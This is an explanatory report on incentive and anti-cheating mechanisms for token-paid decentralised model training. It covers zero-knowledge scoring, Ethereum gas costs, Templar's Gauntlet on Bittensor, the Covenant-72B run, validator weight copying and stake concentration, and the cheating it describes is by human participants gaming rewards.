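The most direct fix is to compare each update with the average of the others, so that noise would score close to zero at any stage of training. Sendros and colleagues note that this would make the zero-knowledge proof more complex, because each participant would have to prove its score against a different average. Scaling all updates to the same length, as RFFL does, should also help. Ten equally long updates in unrelated directions would each score only 0.32. However, honest participants whose updates had little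 in common would also fail.

Sendros and colleagues also suggest a pass mark that changes during training. This might have kept honest participants in for longer, but it couldn't have separated them from participants submitting noise at the end, when noise scored higher on average than honest work. Stopping training before that point would avoid the problem but give up any further improvement. A moving average of past scores would include the noise's poor early scores, but a participant could train honestly at first and switch to noise later. Shapley values avoid the comparison with the average but need far more computation. The study tested none of these changes.

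The experiment used one small network on an easy dataset, and noise would start to pass at a different round with other models. It also assumed an honest server that sees every update, so it hid scores from the public but did not use secure aggregation.

More seriously, the proof isn't tied to the score the server assigned. A free-rider with a score of 6 could put 90 in its envelope and pass in the first round. Sendros and colleagues propose that the server sign each score together with the round number and the participant's address, and that the proof cover that signature.

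To deal with a dishonest server, Lesaignoux and colleagues have the server publish zero-knowledge proofs that it excluded updates whose cosine similarity fell below a threshold and correctly combined the rest. Observers can't tell which updates it excluded, or how many. The server could produce the proofs within minutes, and accuracy under attack fell by less than 4% on average. But the server still sees every update. It also compares each update with a sum that includes that update, and the proofs would show that it had followed this rule even if the rule favoured noise.

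### What a ledger costs and what it secures

Ethereum charges for each operation in units called gas. Sendros and colleagues measured the gas needed to pay $N$ participants in one transaction:

$$\text{public: } 82{,}253 + 60{,}738\,N \qquad\qquad \text{hidden: } 80{,}300 + 61{,}509\,N$$

Since December 2025, Ethereum has limited each transaction to about 16.8 million gas. One transaction can therefore pay at most 274 participants with public scores or 271 with hidden ones, and paying 5,000 participants would take 19 transactions. For larger groups, Sendros and colleagues recommend a layer-2 network, which processes transactions separately and records only a summary on the main chain. The costs grow in proportion to the number of participants, whereas those of the Zurich system, where everyone can rate everyone else, grow roughly with the square of that number.

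Checking the proofs uses more gas than making the payments. Over 20 rounds, the public contract used 13.0 million gas. The hidden one would use an estimated 29.8 million with a real proof checker instead of the experiment's simplified one. A system that works properly would probably use more, because the totals imply only 78 proofs, as most participants failed to reach the pass mark. If all ten had passed in every round, 200 proofs would have used about 58 million gas, not counting payments.

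Even when the scores are hidden, anyone can see on the ledger which addresses passed, when they submitted their proofs and when they spent their tokens.

In *FLAI Protocol*, Yune and Balan (2026) calculate scores inside a secure enclave, a protected part of a processor that can certify which program it ran. They acknowledge that enclaves can leak information through side channels and that public records may reveal when participants took part. They report using about 210,000 gas per round, which would be enough to pay only two participants at the rates Sendros and colleagues measured. Their simulations had up to 500 participants, and they don't explain how that much gas could cover everyone's payments.

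A ledger secures the record of scores and payments, and a proof or an enclave can show that a computer calculated a score correctly. In round 18 of the experiment by Sendros and colleagues, a noise update scored 68, which was above the pass mark. The server had calculated the score correctly, so none of these checks would have revealed that the participant had done no training.

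## Have token-paid training networks held up in real use?

The Templar project pays strangers tokens to train language models together. It assigns each participant public text to train on, so others can check whether the participant's update fits that text.

Templar was built on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays for AI work in a currency called TAO. Bittensor has 128 subnets, each with its own task and rules. In each subnet, participants (called miners) do the work and validators rate it. Maymin (2026), in *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets*, reports that 41% of new tokens go to participants, 41% to validators and 18% to the subnet's owner. Maymin, who co-owns a Bittensor project, estimates that the network paid out about $1.2 million a day in March 2026.

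### How Gauntlet scores a participant

*Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes Gauntlet, Templar's scoring system. Participants upload their updates to cloud storage within a short time window, and validators download them.

Validators first run quick checks on many participants. An update fails if it is late, missing or in the wrong format. Each participant also sends two values from every block of its model's parameters, and fails if these show its model is more than about three training steps from the validator's.

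The main test takes more computing power, so validators run it on only a few participants per round. They measure the model's loss on a random sample of text $D$ before and after applying the update:

$$s(D) = L(\theta, D) - L(\theta - \beta\,\Delta, D)$$

Here $\theta$ is the current model, $\Delta$ is the participant's update and $\beta$ is a small step size. If the loss falls from 3.000 to 2.998, the score is 0.002. An update that makes the model worse gets a negative score.

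These scores vary a lot from round to round, even for a participant that always does the same thing. Gauntlet therefore uses only the order of the scores within each round. It feeds that order into OpenSkill, a rating method for multiplayer games, which gradually builds a rating for each participant.

A copied update could still earn a good rating, since it lowers the loss as much as the original. To catch copying, validators also test the update on the text they assigned to that participant. Training on a text should help most on that text, so Gauntlet keeps a running average of which score is higher:

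$$\mu \leftarrow \gamma\mu + (1-\gamma)\,\operatorname{sign}\bigl(s(D_{\text{assigned}}) - s(D_{\text{random}})\bigr)$$

If an honest participant's update helps more on its assigned text in 80% of tests, its $\mu$ will average 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. A copier's update has no special connection to the copier's assigned text, so its $\mu$ will average about zero. The final score is $\mu$ times the rating, so the copier's score will be almost zero too. Each failed quick check also multiplies $\mu$ by 0.75, so five failures in a row reduce it to about 24% of its earlier value.

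This test should also catch a free-rider that predicts the next update from past models, as in the ACE attack. But it records only which score is higher, not by how much, so a free-rider might pass by adding a little training on its assigned text to a copied or predicted update. Lidin and colleagues didn't test this.

Each participant's payment is proportional to the square of the difference between their score and the lowest score in the group. This is meant to discourage people from splitting their hardware among several identities. If the lowest score is zero, an identity that scores 20 earns four times as much as one that scores 10, so splitting it into two identities that score 10 each would roughly halve the owner's earnings. Splitting would still pay if each half kept more than 71% of the full score.

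### The first open run

Lidin and colleagues used Gauntlet to train a model with 1.2 billion parameters over 20,000 rounds. Anyone could join, and each round combined the updates of the 15 highest-scoring participants. The finished model did about as well as one trained conventionally for the same number of steps. Both scored 51.0% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages. The comparison is loose because nobody could measure how much text the participants processed. They processed an estimated 100–200 billion text tokens (word fragments), compared with 120 billion for the conventional model.

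In the first half of the run, the open model improved faster than the conventional one. Lidin and colleagues take this as a sign that participants processed extra text or tuned their training to earn more. According to *τemplar*, a page on Bittensor's educational site, Learn Bittensor, participants who ran only the standard code lost their places. This is better evidence that payment changes behaviour than the laboratory studies, whose simulated participants couldn't respond to rewards, but there was no unpaid run for comparison.

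The controlled tests were much narrower. They simulated one ordinary participant, one that processed twice as much text and one whose model was three rounds out of date. The ratings separated them correctly, but the tests included no copying or poisoning.

### Covenant-72B

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, March 2026) reports the largest test of Gauntlet, a run that trained a model with 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion text tokens. The model had 60 times as many parameters as the one from the first run.

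Participants didn't need approval, but they were expected to have at least eight Nvidia B200 processors, which rules out most individuals. Lidin and colleagues counted at least 70 participants by network identity. They call this a minimum because identities can pass to new owners, although one owner could also have run several. *Agora* (2026) describes a later open run that used mostly consumer graphics cards. Its 330 contributing computers trained a smaller model, with 8.6 billion parameters, over 40 days.

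The table compares Covenant-72B's accuracy, in per cent, with that of two models of similar size that their developers trained in data centres.

| Test | Covenant-72B | LLM360 K2 | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
| MMLU (academic and professional subjects) | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| HellaSwag (endings of passages) | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |
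| Training text, trillions of tokens | 1.1 | 1.4 | 2.0 |

The results are close, though the models also differ in training data and methods. As Clark points out in *ImportAI 449*, the comparison is with a fairly old model, LLaMA 2, which came out in 2023. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) identified Templar as the largest active network of its kind, with about one three-hundredth of the effective computing power of a leading AI data centre.

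Validators filtered the updates with Gauntlet and scaled them relative to their median length, so no single participant could dominate the average. An average of 24.4 participants submitted updates each round, and 16.9 of those updates went into the model, so validators left out about 31%. Some of these failed the checks or were low quality, but others may have exceeded the limit of 20 per round. The paper doesn't separate these cases, so the 31% isn't a measure of cheating.

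The model's quality is good evidence that the system could cope with whatever participants sent, but weaker evidence that it can resist a determined attacker, because nobody knows how many participants were hostile. Lidin and colleagues didn't plant any attackers or repeat the run without Gauntlet, and ordinary benchmarks wouldn't reveal a backdoor.

Validators caused some of the trouble. Templar Research's progress report, *Checkpoint-One*, describes validators running out of memory, which could leave participants with outdated models. An honest participant could then fail the synchronisation check. The team made the validators more stable and revised the reward rules to reduce late and out-of-date submissions.

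### Earning tokens without the intended work

Templar's participants tried several of the strategies that researchers had studied in simulations. Learn Bittensor reports that some copied updates from other participants' storage, while others did good work until their scores were high, then switched off their machines and kept earning rewards from their reputations. Gauntlet limits the second strategy by including the current top 15 participants in its quick checks, so a participant that stops submitting soon loses its place.

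One Christmas Day, an attacker disrupted the whole Templar subnet by sending updates with very large values. According to Learn Bittensor, the developers spent 48 hours fixing the problem. Reputation alone doesn't stop a first attack, so the design that Lidin and colleagues described in 2025 also limits the effect of each update. Templar scales all updates to the same length before combining them, then uses only the sign of each combined change.

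Other subnets had to change their rules too. Subnet 9 once had participants train separate models and paid only the winner. Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)*, say that this encouraged participants to hoard their models. They replaced the contest with a system in which participants train parts of one model together. On Gradients, another training subnet, some participants found the test data and trained on it, according to TAO Daily's *From Exploits to Excellence*. The operators added artificial test data that participants couldn't identify, and disqualified anyone who did suspiciously badly on it. TAO Daily is a Bittensor community outlet, so its account of a successful repair comes from a friendly source.

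A subnet can also reduce the rewards available to cheaters. Templar destroyed ("burned") half of its participants' rewards during the Covenant-72B run, according to TAO Daily's *Why is Templar (SN3) Currently Burning 95% to 100% of Miner Emissions?*. After the run, it replaced training with a contest to write the most efficient training code. It burned 95% of the rewards and paid the rest to the winner, who still earned about $5,000 a day. If the operators detected cheating, they burned all the rewards.

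### Validators who copy one another

Validators are paid too, and many found that they could earn more by copying ratings than by testing anyone's work. This is because Bittensor takes the median rating for each participant, weighted by the validators' stakes, and lowers any higher rating to that level. Validators earn more when their ratings are lowered less.

Suppose the median ratings for three participants are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, and an honest validator rates them 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. Bittensor lowers the first rating to the median of 0.40, so the honest validator keeps a total of 0.90. A copier that submits the three medians keeps 1.00 and earns more, even though the honest validator did the work and may have been right about the first participant.

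*Weight Copying in Bittensor* (2024), a working paper from Bittensor's developer, the Opentensor Foundation, proposed temporarily hiding the ratings so that copiers would have only old ones to work from. The proposal uses the same hash-then-reveal method that Witt and colleagues apply to participants' answers.

The foundation tested the idea with past ratings and stakes from 30 subnets. It added a simulated copier with 5% of the stake and hid the ratings for up to about a day. A long enough delay pushed the copier's earnings per token below the median validator's in 20 subnets, but the copier stayed ahead in the other ten.

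Even in the 20 successful cases, copying remained worthwhile. A copier could instead stake its tokens through another validator, but it would pay an 18% commission. By the paper's calculation, it should switch only if copying earns less than 82% of what the median validator earns, and its earnings never fell that far in any subnet. *Solving the Free-Rider Problem in Bittensor* (Liu, Yu and Steeves, 2024) reports from the same data that hiding the ratings lowered a copier's relative earnings by only 0–11%.

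Longer delays also put honest newcomers at risk, because the subnet may remove them before validators recognise their work. The working paper advises subnet owners to extend newcomers' protection from removal by the length of the delay.

Bittensor has since strengthened the defence in two ways. Liu and colleagues describe a rule that pays validators more for backing an underrated participant early, which validators who copy old ratings can't do. In December 2024, Bittensor also launched a version of the hiding scheme that keeps ratings encrypted for several rating periods (Taostats, *Commit Reveal 3.0*).

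These changes haven't fully solved the problem. Learn Bittensor's *The Weight Copying Problem*, updated in August 2026, claims that hiding ratings makes copying impossible, but admits that hiding them fails when participants' rankings barely change, because old ratings are still accurate. TrustedStake, a firm that manages stakes, says the difference in returns between copiers and honest validators is now negligible, according to TAO Daily's *TrustedStake Pledges to Fight Weight Copying*. If so, copying may still be the better choice, since a copier earns about the same without paying for the testing.

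### Who controls the rewards?

Because stake determines how much a validator's ratings count, a few wealthy validators can decide what everyone earns. Lui and Sun (2025), in *Bittensor Protocol*, examined records from all 64 subnets active between March 2023 and February 2025. In the median subnet, the richest 1% of accounts, counting both participants and validators, held 90% of the stake. Among validators alone, the richest 1% held a median of 66%. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of accounts held enough stake to form a majority.

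Participants' rewards also correlated more strongly with stake (roughly 0.5–0.8) than with performance (0.1–0.3). The performance measure came from the validators' own ratings, so it isn't independent evidence of quality. Lui and Sun work at FLock.io, which runs a competing token project, but they used public blockchain records that others can check.

The day after their data end, Bittensor changed how it divides rewards among subnets. Each subnet now has its own token, which investors buy with TAO. Maymin explains that a subnet's share of new TAO at first depended on its token's price and, since November 2025, has depended on how much TAO investors add or withdraw. Good training can attract investors, but a subnet can also lose income because a large investor sells.

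Covenant AI, the company behind Templar, left Bittensor in April 2026 amid a public dispute. Its founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of controlling the network while presenting it as decentralised. Dare said that Steeves had suspended rewards to the company's subnets and sold tokens to put pressure on it, according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026). Bittensor's token, TAO, fell from $338 to $285 within two hours, which also reduced the value of the earnings of participants and validators on every other subnet.

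Steeves replied that he had no power to suspend rewards. He said in The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026) that he had sold some of his tokens in subnets that weren't running, and that this affected their rewards in the same way as any other investor's sale. He didn't respond to the claim that he controlled the three-person group that approves changes to the network. In both accounts, his sales put downward pressure on the subnets' income, but the accounts differ on his motives and his other powers.

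Most of the evidence about Bittensor comes from people with money at stake. Covenant AI ran the subnet whose results it reported, and Steeves co-wrote both the 2025 Gauntlet paper and, with Liu and Yu, the study of copying. Epoch AI is more independent, although one of Gauntlet's other designers commented on its article.

### What carries over to private data

Templar's strongest check depends on validators having the same text as the participants. A hospital in ordinary federated learning keeps its records private, so a validator can't test whether an update fits them. Templar's validators also examine updates one at a time, which secure aggregation would prevent.

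Assigning the data also avoids most of the difficulty with non-IID data. Templar's participants all draw from the same pool of text, so honest updates should be similar, and a low score is more likely to mean that a participant did less work or had a technical fault. But because the pool is shared, Covenant-72B provides no evidence about how often Gauntlet would underrate honest participants with unusual data, such as the rare-disease clinic.

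Some of Gauntlet's methods could still work with private data. A server with suitable test examples can measure the loss before and after each update, rank participants over many rounds and limit the length of updates. Gauntlet's problems would also remain, since participants can still stop working once they have a good reputation, and validators can still copy one another's ratings.

The Templar results provide little evidence about slashing, because participants that fail Gauntlet's checks lose their scores and future income but not a deposit. The experiment by Dong and colleagues, which FLock.io partly funded, confiscated stakes only from simulated participants, so it can't show whether FLock.io's penalties would deter people who could lose real money.
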